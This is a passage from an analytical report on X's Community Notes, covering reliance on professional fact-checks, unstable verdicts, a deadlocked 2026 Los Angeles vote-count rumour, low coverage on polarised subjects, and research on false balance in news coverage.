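A match between a note and a professional fact-check is independent confirmation only if the note's contributor did not get the answer from the fact-checker. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) examined the links in 664,000 English notes written up to January 2025 and found that at least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated not helpful.

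An earlier study had put the overall share at 1.2%. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking sections as ordinary news. They also found that links to fact-checks were especially common in notes on posts that a short note can't fully address by itself because they are tied to a conspiracy theory or a broader narrative, such as the claim that Michelle Obama is a man.

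Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, extended the question to other languages, using 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. They counted only links to organisations accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network, and 3.2% of notes had one. Raters found 12.7% of those notes helpful, compared with 8.1% of the rest. About 5% of helpful notes and 1% of unhelpful ones had such a link, a pattern similar to the one in English.

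The table shows the ten languages with more than 100 notes that linked to an accredited fact-checker.

| Language | Notes with such a link | Share of these rated helpful | Share of all notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 3.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| French | 5.3% | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| Portuguese | 3.4% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| Japanese | 1.7% | 25.2% | 11.6% |
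| German | 3.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Italian | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Turkish | 2.1% | 26.0% | 16.5% |
| Polish | 2.6% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Hebrew | 1.8% | 17.9% | 12.0% |

Notes that linked to fact-checkers did much better in English, Japanese and Turkish, but not in Portuguese, Polish or Italian. Italian contributors cited fact-checkers most often, yet their notes did no better for it. More than three-quarters of their fact-checker links went to organisations that publish mainly in another language. Language can't be the whole explanation, because 55% of the Japanese notes with such links also cited foreign-language organisations.

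These figures also don't prove that a link to a fact-check persuades raters, because claims that professionals have already checked may simply be easier to settle. Borenstein and colleagues found that raters more often praised the sources of notes with such links, but also more often marked those sources as missing or unreliable.

Since 93% of helpful English notes contain no link to a fact-checker, borrowing from cited fact-checks can't explain most of the notes' accuracy. But studies that compare notes with fact-checks cover only posts that a fact-checker has also addressed, where borrowing is easiest. Some borrowing will also be hidden, because a contributor can read a fact-check and then cite the document it relied on. If 30% of the notes in such a study repeated a fact-check and 80% of all the notes agreed with the fact-checkers, only 71% of the other notes would have agreed.

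Saeed and colleagues offer some evidence that contributors work independently of professional fact-checkers. In their data, the two groups used largely different websites, and contributors sometimes reached the correct verdict long before the professionals did, so they can't have copied the fact-check in those cases. A study restricted to notes written before the matching fact-check would be a much better test of what contributors can do alone.

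Borrowing from fact-checkers doesn't make a note less accurate, but it matters if a platform intends to do without them, because all the measurements of notes' accuracy come from a period when contributors could draw on their work. Stewart and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to reduce their output after Meta's decision to end its partnerships, and 8% said they might close.

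### Wrong notes that raters never approved

The note that misdated the video of the "No Kings" protest in Boston spread as a screenshot, but it does not count against precision because it never reached published status. Raters also rejected the counter-note that defended the Air Force One rumour, but they approved the heart-disease note with the irrelevant source and the 89 health notes that misused their evidence. They probably also approved the one inaccurate vaccine note.

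### How stable is a published verdict?

X recalculates a note's status as new ratings arrive, but for most notes it stops after two weeks. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes displayed between November 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their published status. Other things being equal, the odds of losing it were about 17% higher for notes on health posts and 18% higher for notes on political posts, but 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes on posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers were also more likely to lose it.

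Publishing a note attracts new ratings. The number of ratings immediately jumped by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and by 17.3% for notes that stayed. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less so. When the researchers reran the scoring without the later ratings from raters who usually disagreed with the author, the notes that had disappeared scored higher.

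The researchers conclude that polarised or strategic rating, rather than poor quality, causes most of these losses. The rerun alone is weak evidence for this, since removing critics will usually raise a score and bridging is supposed to give critics weight. Stronger evidence is that these opponents turned more negative even towards notes that cited high-quality websites. But a note can cite a good website and still be poor, and the researchers did not check the notes' accuracy.

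Some of the pressure is organised. Besides the Telegram appeal against the note about Jacqueline Kennedy, the Columbia Journalism Review found at least twenty other cases in which the same channel or a second one urged subscribers to rate against notes.

A few very active raters can also affect which notes are published, even without a campaign. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of all ratings. The researchers used X's public code to recalculate every note's status without the most active raters. When they removed the top 10 of roughly 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) lost that status. When they removed the top 10,000, less than 1% of raters, only 69% of the notes rated not helpful either before or after the removal had that rating both times.

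The most active raters were also the most politically divided, judging by whose posts they defended. This measure could mistake some careful raters for partisans if they mostly see false posts from one party. Nudo and colleagues also did not test removing an equal number of ratings at random, so part of the instability after removing these raters may come from having fewer ratings.

Instability on this scale probably removes many accurate notes. Suppose X publishes 1,000 notes, 950 of them accurate, and 300 later disappear. Even if all 50 inaccurate notes are among the 300, the other 250 are accurate. If accurate and inaccurate notes disappear at the same rate, 285 of the lost notes are accurate, and 95% of the remaining notes are still accurate. If more of the published notes were accurate to begin with, more of the lost notes would have to be accurate too.

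## Which true corrections fail to win agreement?

Some notes appear for a while before losing their published status, but far more never appear, and many of these are accurate. Coverage can fail badly even on a simple question with plenty of raters, as it did with a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election in June 2026.

### None of 24,000 votes

Los Angeles held a nonpartisan mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. The three leading candidates were Mayor Karen Bass and Councilmember Nithya Raman, both Democrats, and Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality TV star. At about 8:35 that evening, news sites briefly showed an update that added more than 24,000 votes, none of them for Pratt. People took screenshots of the update and called it fraud. Elon Musk wrote, "They're not even trying to hide the fraud anymore," according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies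 about L.A. vote count* (2026).

The sites took their numbers from the Associated Press, whose automated feed had picked up a single county update in two parts, a minute apart. The table uses the totals from McCullough's (2026) PolitiFact article, *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes*.

| | Before the update | After the first part | After both parts | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass | 117,579 | 130,429 | 130,429 | 12,850 |
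| Pratt | 86,323 | 86,323 | 108,193 | 21,870 |
| Raman | 61,949 | 71,470 | 71,470 | 9,521 |
| All candidates | 308,878 | 333,712 | 357,311 | 48,433 |

The screenshots captured the totals after the first part. Once the second part arrived, Pratt had gained more votes than either of his rivals.

Anyone could check this. The county said that Pratt had received votes in every update it released. Justin Grimmer, a political scientist at Stanford University, told the Los Angeles Times that he had downloaded the data feed and found the two parts 41 seconds apart. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Voter fraud or a ‘red mirage’?* (2026) also explained that the screenshots captured incomplete data in a changing feed. *DOJ debunks social media claim of discrepancy in LA mayor vote count* (Iyer, 2026) reports that Bill Essayli, a Trump appointee who leads the US attorney's office in Los Angeles,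 reviewed the county's records and called the claim false. Essayli's statement is the kind of evidence that Goodin values most, because it contradicted Essayli's own political side.

DiResta examined Community Notes data downloaded on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly rebutted the claim and eight defended it. None of the 60 reached "helpful" status.

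The NoteTracker dashboard classed nearly all of the notes as "No Consensus", which means they had enough ratings but raters were deadlocked. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check. She worked from the notes and their status history, which don't show how each camp voted, so the partisan split is an inference, though a plausible one, since the facts were clear and the rumour helped one side.

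None of the 51 accurate notes passed, a poor result even for election notes. X publishes about 7.4% of election notes, by a count described below. If each of the 51 had independently had that chance, the probability of none passing would be about 2%. But the notes made the same point to overlapping groups of raters, so they were not independent and are better evidence of one complete failure than of 51 separate ones.

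### What a missing note can mean

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes an October 2026 study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard looked for notes on 189 X posts that matched false claims in its database about the US midterm elections. By the next day, 13 had a note and 176 (93.1%) did not. The falsehoods came from both sides. One post without a note, from a liberal user, showed a doctored image of a pro-Trump billboard.

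The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes NewsGuard as saying that X failed to flag 93.1% of false claims, but the figure is a share of posts. Because NewsGuard was tracking only 27 midterm claims, many posts must have repeated the same ones, and a single widely copied rumour could raise the percentage considerably.

A post can also lack a note for reasons unrelated to disagreement, often because nobody has written one. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analyses 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. X lets ordinary users request notes, but contributors had proposed one for only 12.5% of the posts with a request.

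Other notes get too few ratings. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) found that 17% of English notes and 15% of Spanish notes had received no ratings by early 2025. Raters are especially scarce in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X publishes 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the shortfall comes from a lack of raters, not disagreement among them.

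Delay is another possible explanation, given the typical lag of more than 15 hours. Bertani and colleagues cite research that puts the half-life of reposts on X at about six hours. At that rate, more than 80% of a post's reposts happen within 15 hours. But delay can't explain every case in NewsGuard's sample. One post called a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas County proof of fraud, and it still had no note more than seven months later.

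Only disagreement among people who have rated a note tests whether cross-partisan agreement is a good proxy for accuracy. NewsGuard's study doesn't separate this disagreement from the other reasons a correction can fail. Its 93.1% figure therefore measures how little protection X's readers had, not how often raters reject true corrections.

The same problem affects two figures from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es (2025). No note was visible on more than 90% of the posts about the Valencia floods that it had debunked, or on 85% of the posts that European fact-checkers had debunked during the 2024 European Parliament elections.

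The Center for Countering Digital Hate measured coverage more closely by looking at misleading posts for which someone had already written an accurate note. X was not showing the note to ordinary users on 209 of 283 such posts about the 2024 US election, so coverage in that sample was about 26%. Some of the hidden notes may not yet have had enough ratings or time to be shown, so the share of the gap caused by disagreement is unknown.

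### Divisive subjects

If disagreement blocks accurate notes, publication rates should be lowest on the subjects that divide people most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti first checked whether the line of disagreement that X infers from ratings is political. They estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries by looking at which members of parliament the accounts followed. In every country, X's line matched the main political divide reasonably well.

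They then compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published | Election rate as a share of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% | 47% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% | 75% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% | 76% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% | 72% |

By contrast, X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Hardly anyone has a political reason to defend a scam.

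Andreou and Sirivianos found the same pattern in data from June 2026, using keywords to sort notes by subject. X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud, 12.6% on Ukraine and Russia, 9.0% on COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. Nearly all the vaccine notes that medical reviewers graded were accurate, yet X publishes a smaller share of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines than of notes overall.

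Neither study graded the notes for accuracy, so notes on divisive subjects might fail more often because they are less accurate. Suppose that X publishes the same share of accurate notes on every subject and hardly any false ones. Accuracy alone could then explain the American gap in the table only if the share of accurate notes were less than half as high among election notes as among notes in general. If 80% of all notes were accurate, only 38% of election notes could be. In the Los Angeles case, 51 of 60 notes were accurate. One rumour is too little evidence to settle the matter, but it is hard to believe that accuracy explains the whole gap.

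The gap also appears between individual accounts. Among posts with a proposed note, about 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign had a published one. These figures cover only posts that still existed when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected them. Authors delete posts with published notes more often than other posts, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

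### A second line of disagreement

People can also disagree about a note for reasons that have little to do with left and right. X's model has only one line, so Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its basic equation to 212.9 million ratings with two factors for each rater and note:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u1 · f_n1 + f_u2 · f_n2

Extra lines always let a model fit its own data more closely, so the second line was tested by comparing how well models with different numbers of lines predicted ratings that had been held back. On a smaller set of ratings, the typical error was 0.377 with no lines, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second line therefore adds real information, and the third adds almost none.

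The first line looks like ordinary left-right politics. On the second, notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine are furthest from the centre, while notes about immigration and cryptocurrency are close to it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics.

That label is tentative because they didn't measure anyone's trust directly. They showed that a second dimension, estimated from how people rated notes on other subjects, helps predict how the same people rate notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine. The subject matter of the notes can't explain this, but a viewpoint that people carry from one subject to another could. The test doesn't show that this viewpoint is trust, and part of the second dimension may reflect differences between regions or languages.

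To measure the effect on publication, they looked at notes with at least 100 ratings and selected the fifth that divided raters least along the political line. They sorted these into five groups by distance from the centre of the second line. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest the centre and 11.7% in the group furthest from it. The minimum matters because notes further out on the second line attract fewer ratings. Without it, the published share fell by a larger proportion, from 45.8% to 2.7%.

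In a hypothetical example, a note cites a public health agency that 70% of raters in each party trust and 30% distrust. Those who trust the agency find the note helpful, and the rest find it unhelpful. As in the earlier worked example, μ is 0.5 and the penalties are left out. Both parties' average approval on the political line is 0.7, so the note intercept is 0.20 and the note factor is 0. The note falls well short of the 0.40 threshold even though it doesn't divide the parties.

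Now add a second line, with trusting raters at +0.8 and distrustful raters at −0.8:

0.5 + i_n + 0.8 f_n2 = 1

0.5 + i_n − 0.8 f_n2 = 0

The solution is i_n = 0 and f_n2 = 0.625. The model now explains the ratings perfectly, but the intercept has fallen from 0.20 to 0. In the real data, too, the politically undivided notes that lay furthest out on the second line had a slightly lower average intercept with two lines (0.563) than with one (0.581). (These intercepts are on a different scale from X's thresholds.)

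Adding a second line to the model would therefore not by itself get these notes published, but it would let a platform see where their support comes from. With one line, a note that trusting people in both parties like looks much the same as a note that everyone finds mediocre.

Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of these notes may be less helpful on their merits, and they didn't check whether the notes were accurate. A note that cites an agency's conclusion without explaining the evidence could be poor and also divide raters by whether they trust the agency. The drop from 71.5% to 11.7% links this kind of disagreement to non-publication, but it doesn't measure how many true corrections are lost.

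The second line probably doesn't explain the Los Angeles case, because notes about elections, immigration and guns vary almost entirely along the political line. Trust in election officials may follow party loyalty, in which case a separate line for trust would add no information.

### Why raters withhold approval

A rater who rejects a true note may sincerely believe the rumour. The Los Angeles screenshots, for example, showed totals that real news sites had displayed. If raters are sincere, a clear explanation should persuade many of them, just as many people in KFF's poll changed their view of foreign aid spending once they heard the true figure.

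Other raters may be cheerleading, which means giving the answer that helps their party whether or not they believe it. Community Notes raters lose standing when their rating differs from a note's final verdict, but as Alimohammadi and colleagues explain, only "helpful" and "not helpful" count as verdicts. If enough raters on one side reject a true note, it gets neither verdict, and none of them loses standing.

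Some raters may accept a note's facts but still dislike it because they feel the post expresses a larger truth. Someone convinced that California's elections are corrupt might see a note about a one-minute data lag as a distraction.

Distrust of the sources would produce the same ratings. The accurate notes in Los Angeles cited the county's results page, the feed of the election data company Decision Desk HQ, and a project that visualises the county's data. All three carry the county's numbers, so someone who thinks the county is rigging the count would have reason to distrust all of them.

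Essayli's statement came from outside the county, but it still left room for suspicion. Iyer reports that Essayli had alleged earlier the same day that there was evidence of election fraud in California. A reader could believe everything he said and still think someone had rigged the election. DiResta argues that people who have heard for years that every referee is corrupt will see agreement among more sources as a sign of a bigger plot. If she is right, no citation would have won the notes enough agreement.

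These motives call for different responses. Clearer notes would help with sincere mistakes, sources that sceptics already trust would help with distrust, and rewards for accuracy would reduce cheerleading. But a platform can't identify the motive from the ratings, because a cheerleader can tick the box for unreliable sources as easily as a genuine sceptic can. An experiment could separate the motives. Paying some raters to match a reference standard should change how cheerleaders rate, and showing different raters the same note with different sources should change how distrustful raters do. No published study of Community Notes appears to have done this.

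The system's design may add to the problem. Bertani and colleagues point out that a "not helpful" rating often takes less effort, since a rater only has to spot one flaw, whereas a careful "helpful" rating means checking that the sources support the note. Scoring raters may also steer them towards easier subjects. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared posts before and after X introduced this scoring in autumn 2022. The share of posts whose first note became "helpful" rose from 6.2% to 19.9% on uncontroversial topics, but only from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial ones.

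X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which probably explains why both figures rose. It may also explain some of the difference between them, if more uncontroversial notes were already close to the threshold. However, notes on divisive subjects most need approval from raters on the smaller side of the political line, and the share of those raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

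### Precision at the expense of coverage

The designers accepted low coverage in exchange for precision, and a missing note does not mean that a post is true. The strict rule also did some good in Los Angeles. It held back the eight notes that defended the rumour, as well as an early version of a note by X's own AI writing tool on the original viral post, which had 2.9 million views. Publishing that early version would have been worse than publishing nothing, because the tool had confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites displayed without noticing that the claim based on it was false.

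High precision may also be part of why people trust notes. ISD found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust them, but that the features that support this trust make the system less effective on polarising subjects.

The defence works only if readers don't take a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate, but they might. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If notes work the same way, each note on a scam could make an uncorrected election rumour slightly more believable, even if nobody intends the missing note as an endorsement.

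Low coverage can also discourage the people who write notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) used a regression discontinuity design to compare notes that scored just above the cut-off for publication with notes that scored just below it. Because these notes have nearly identical scores, a difference in what their writers do next is probably due to publication. Having a note published led people to write more notes afterwards, but only about 10% of notes are published, and the share is falling.

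Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that X determines how much divisive content stays unresolved when it sets the model's threshold and penalties. The designers' preference for precision justifies a high threshold, but it doesn't show that the current one is right for elections, when a correction that arrives after the vote is of little use.

### Possible repairs

Lowering the threshold would be the simplest change, but it would help only notes that already come close to passing. In the earlier worked example, a note that one camp strongly supports and the other rejects has an intercept of about 0, whether it is true or false. A threshold low enough for the true ones to pass would let the false ones pass too.

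A rule that used a second line of disagreement could be stricter or looser than the present one. If notes had to win agreement across both lines, even fewer would pass. If agreement across either line were enough, X could publish the invented note about the health agency because people in both parties who trust institutions like it, or a note promoting a useless cure because people in both parties who distrust institutions like it. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open. A platform that counted only agreement among people who trust institutions would be taking a side on which sources are reliable, which bridging was meant to avoid.

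Alimohammadi and colleagues propose changing how much each rater counts. They first fit the usual model and measure how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions. They then fit it again, giving rater u the weight:

w_u = 1 / σ_u²

Here σ_u² is the average squared gap between the rater's actual and predicted ratings. Someone whose ratings typically miss the prediction by 0.1 gets a weight of 100, and someone who misses by 0.4 gets 6.25, so the first person counts 16 times as much. Raters no longer have to agree with the final verdict to keep their influence. In predicting the following week's ratings, the method had an average error 5.7% lower than the standard model's and a median error 28% lower.

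This would remove one reason to conform, which could make agreement more informative. But the method gives more weight to people whose ratings are predictable, and those people can be wrong. Someone who always votes with their party would get a high weight, because their position on the line explains nearly every rating they give. In Los Angeles, the method might have strengthened the deadlock. The researchers tested whether it predicts ratings better, not whether it selects more accurate notes.

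To reward accuracy itself, a platform would need some notes whose accuracy was already known, so it would have to rely on fact-checkers again.

Notes that link to fact-checkers' work are, on average, published more often and sooner. In Maldita.es's data from 2024, X published 12% of them, compared with 8.3% of all notes, according to heise online's *Fact checkers accelerate Community Notes on X*. Maldita.es's *Faster and more useful* (2025) reports that they also appeared 90 minutes sooner. In the United States, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of notes citing fact-checks were published, and 26.9% when the note's author was on the right. The higher figure fits the idea that people give more weight to a source when someone from their own side, or someone unexpected, cites it, but it could also come from the subjects these authors choose.

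Even so, about four in five American notes with such links fail to win agreement. A citation leaves the decision with the raters, so it can't settle the matter when they disagree. A stronger arrangement would send fact-checkers the notes that have many ratings but no consensus, starting with those on the most widely viewed posts. The workload could be modest, since one verdict on the Los Angeles rumour would have covered all 29 posts.

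The drawback of using fact-checkers is that many people distrust them, which is why platforms adopted bridging. DiResta thinks the Los Angeles posts would probably have carried labels under the systems platforms used in 2020 or 2022, though many readers dismissed such labels as biased. A platform could limit the damage to trust in notes by displaying fact-checkers' verdicts separately and stating that raters had not agreed. Readers would then know whether a correction was based on agreement between camps or on a professional's judgement. Those who distrust professionals might ignore the verdicts, but others would at least see a correction.

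In a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025) argued that a consensus-based design is poorly suited to polarising topics, however accurate the notes are. Its members have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the Los Angeles case supports their argument. In March 2026 the Board warned that community notes were not a proper substitute for fact-checking, IBTimes UK reports. Even so, Meta said in September that it had begun testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, which The Straits Times describes as a step towards replacing its fact-checking programme there.

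## What happens when the evidence favours one side?

Some factual questions still divide the public long after researchers have settled them. Presenting both sides as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one can mislead people. Media researchers call this false balance. Most research on it concerns journalism, where reporters quote both sides to be fair. Requiring agreement between political camps is another way of being fair to both, so it may carry a similar risk.

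### Climate change in American newspapers

The best-known study of false balance is Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned "global warming". They found 3,543 articles, excluding opinion pieces and letters, and read a random sample of 636.

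The researchers recorded how each article treated the claim that human activity contributes to warming. They took the scientific view mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In a trial run, the two coders worked separately and agreed 93% of the time.

| How the article treated human causes of warming | Share of the 340 relevant articles |
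|---|---|
| Gave human and purely natural causes roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Mentioned both views but emphasised human causes | 35.29% |
| Mentioned both views but emphasised doubts about human causes | 6.18% |
| Presented only human causes | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff judged that articles reflected the science most closely when they mentioned both views on the causes of global warming but emphasised human causes. About a third of the coverage did this, while more than half gave the two views roughly equal weight, although the evidence favoured human causes.

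They also found that 78.20% of 367 articles gave roughly equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, compulsory ones. They count this as bias too, because they think scientists agreed on the need for compulsory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that climate coverage had a false-balance problem, but objects that the study mixes what the science says with what people ought to do about it. This is a good objection, because whether to make emissions cuts compulsory depends partly on costs and priorities. The 53% figure is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78% figure.

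In 1988 and 1989 most coverage emphasised human causes, as scientists did. From 1990 balanced accounts became the most common, although the IPCC was growing more confident. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the growing politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who gained prominence in the news. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had campaigned on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. Someone who used cross-partisan agreement to judge accuracy might therefore have accepted a statement about human-caused warming in 1988 and rejected it a few years later, when the evidence for it was stronger.

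Industry opponents of climate action tried to exploit journalists' habit of balance. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan, leaked in 1998, that proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A rule that relies on cross-partisan agreement can be exploited in a similar way, since an organised camp can make a settled claim look contested by refusing to endorse it.

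Reporters rarely have the time or expertise to check scientific claims, and quoting both sides is a substitute for doing so. Platforms adopted bridging for much the same reason.

### What balanced reporting does to readers

Experiments can show whether readers were misled, which a count of articles can't. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article that presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, presented only one side, or covered an unrelated topic. Vaccines do not cause autism, but readers of the balanced article were less certain of this and more likely to think that experts disagreed. In a statistical analysis, the belief that experts disagreed accounted for the relationship between reading the balanced article and being less certain.

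In three experiments on climate change, reported in *When fairness is flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2022) also found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when the scientific view appeared alongside it. The contrarian's level of expertise made no difference. Rapp suggests, in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), that some people faced with two apparently equal sides choose the more comforting one.

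Readers in these experiments might have lacked better information about what experts think. Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) rules out this explanation by giving everyone the exact figures. In one experiment, 393 Americans each saw a statement about economics and the percentages of an expert panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also saw one comment from an expert who agreed and one from an expert who disagreed, and they knew how Koehler had chosen the comments.

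When nearly all the experts agreed on a question, the pair of comments made people perceive less agreement and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on questions that divided the experts. Koehler got similar results with film reviews, although the effects were modest.

### Does stating the weight of evidence help?

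The obvious remedy is to tell readers how much support each side has. The BBC moved towards this after the BBC Trust, then its governing body, criticised its science coverage in 2011. According to *A dangerous balancing act*, the Trust found that the BBC had applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and given "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change. A follow-up in 2014 concluded that the criticism still applied. The Trust's guidance that year, quoted by Koehler, was to try to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lies and "make that clear to audiences". The BBC also began offering its reporters workshops on the problem.

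Experimental results differ on how well stating the expert consensus offsets the effect of presenting conflicting views. Imundo and Rapp had some participants read a statement about the broad expert consensus after the contrarian arguments. Those participants' estimates of consensus did not fall, and in some cases rose. An earlier experiment, *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016), found that such statements removed only some of the added uncertainty. In Koehler's experiment, even exact percentages did not cancel the effect of two conflicting comments. The order of presentation probably doesn't explain the difference, because perceived agreement in Koehler's experiment was about the same whether people saw the percentages before or after the comments.

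Giving the better-supported side more speakers does not seem to be enough. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people across three experiments mock television debates about vaccination against an invented disease. Debates with five advocates of vaccination and one opponent protected viewers' attitudes no better than debates with three on each side. A warning about false balance before the debate reduced the harm, at least among the university students they tested.

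That result may not hold elsewhere. *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (2026) tested 307 people using the claim that body language reveals lying, which nearly 90% of experts doubt. Balanced comments again lowered participants' perception of expert consensus, even though they had seen that figure, and a warning had minimal effect. The two studies measured different outcomes, so they could both be right. A warning might protect people's attitudes to a vaccine without correcting their beliefs about what experts think.

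Stating the weight of evidence is still the best-supported remedy, but it is hard to combine with bridging because someone has to decide where the weight lies. The BBC can ask its editors to do that, but a bridging system has no editors.

### Three routes to the same distortion

An agreement rule could distort a settled question by leaving it unanswered, favouring a weaker answer, or giving unequal claims equal space. For example, a post might say that recent global warming is natural. Koehler cites reviews in which about 97% of scientific reports, and about 97% of experts, support the view that warming is human-caused. In this example, contributors propose the three notes below. The approval rates are invented, and the intercept is again the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.5.

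| Proposed note | Approval in camp A | Approval in camp B | Note intercept | Published at a threshold of 0.40? | Published if most of each camp approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950." | 98% | 40% | 0.19 | No | No |
| "Human activity affects the climate, which also varies naturally." | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | Yes | Yes |
| "Some scientists blame human activity for the warming, and others blame natural cycles." | 55% | 90% | 0.23 | No | Yes |

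The plain correction fails under both rules, so if nobody proposes anything else, readers see the post with no note beneath it. Researchers have found that accurate election notes have deadlocked and that X publishes a smaller share of notes on divisive subjects. The R Street Institute also describes a filter in X's software, labelled FIRM_REJECT, that blocks notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. No study appears to have tested whether a missing note makes readers think that scientists are divided, so that part is inference.

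The second note, which has softer wording, is true and passes easily. But someone who thinks humans cause a tenth of the warming can endorse it as readily as someone who thinks they cause nearly all of it, so the camps' agreement is no evidence about how much humans contribute. Delegates in Cairo could likewise all sign a text on "reproductive rights" that they read differently. A check of published notes would count this note as accurate, so a set of notes could score high on precision while avoiding the hard part of every question.

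Nobody appears to have measured how often contributors soften notes to win cross-partisan agreement. It is plausible that they do, because they seem to have adapted to the bridging rule in other ways. But softening can also improve a note, since opponents may object to a real exaggeration. To find out whether softening more often improves notes or weakens them, researchers could ask experts to grade published and unpublished notes on the same posts, without knowing which were published, for accuracy and for how much of the disputed claim each note answers.

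**Equal space.** The third note describes a 97-to-3 split as if it were a tie. Camp B likes it because it treats natural causes as a serious alternative, and just over half of camp A accepts it because it mentions human causes. Researchers have measured how this kind of presentation affects newspaper readers, but not whether an agreement rule would select it. In this example, Community Notes' high threshold excludes the note, while a rule that required only a majority of each camp would publish it. A platform that lowered its threshold so that fewer posts go without a note could therefore end up with more false balance.

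Readers of even a good published note also see the claim it corrects, which appears directly above it. Imundo and Rapp's results suggest that the false claim could still lower some readers' estimate of expert agreement. If so, a note that mentions how many experts support the correction should work better than one that only contradicts the post. This too is an inference from experiments with other kinds of text.

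### Falsehoods are not spread evenly

Evidence from the United States suggests that the two parties are not right equally often, so an agreement rule would probably harm one more than the other. Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Conservatives’ susceptibility to political misperceptions*, studied beliefs about political news over six months in 2019. Every two weeks they picked 20 stories with very high engagement on social media, 10 true and 10 false, and summarised each in a short statement. They then asked a representative panel of Americans, 801 to 908 of whom answered each time, whether the statements were true.

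One study measured how well people told true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Conservatives scored lower than liberals, and the estimated score of strong conservatives was closer to 0.5 than to the score of strong liberals. Conservatives were also more inclined to call a statement true, whether or not it was.

The stories themselves are part of the explanation. Garrett and Bond asked Democratic and Republican crowd workers which party each statement would help if it were true. The table converts their percentages into numbers of statements.

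| | Helped the left | Helped the right | Helped neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 true statements | 78 | 12 | 30 |
| 120 false statements | 28 | 55 | 37 |

People on both sides tend to believe what suits them, which made liberals more accurate and conservatives less accurate in this environment. An average participant's predicted score was 0.63 when 10% of the true statements helped their own party and 0.77 when 90% did. Conservatives still scored lower after Garrett and Bond adjusted for the mix of stories, so the mix does not explain the whole gap. It is unclear from the data whether conservatives scored lower because they are more biased.

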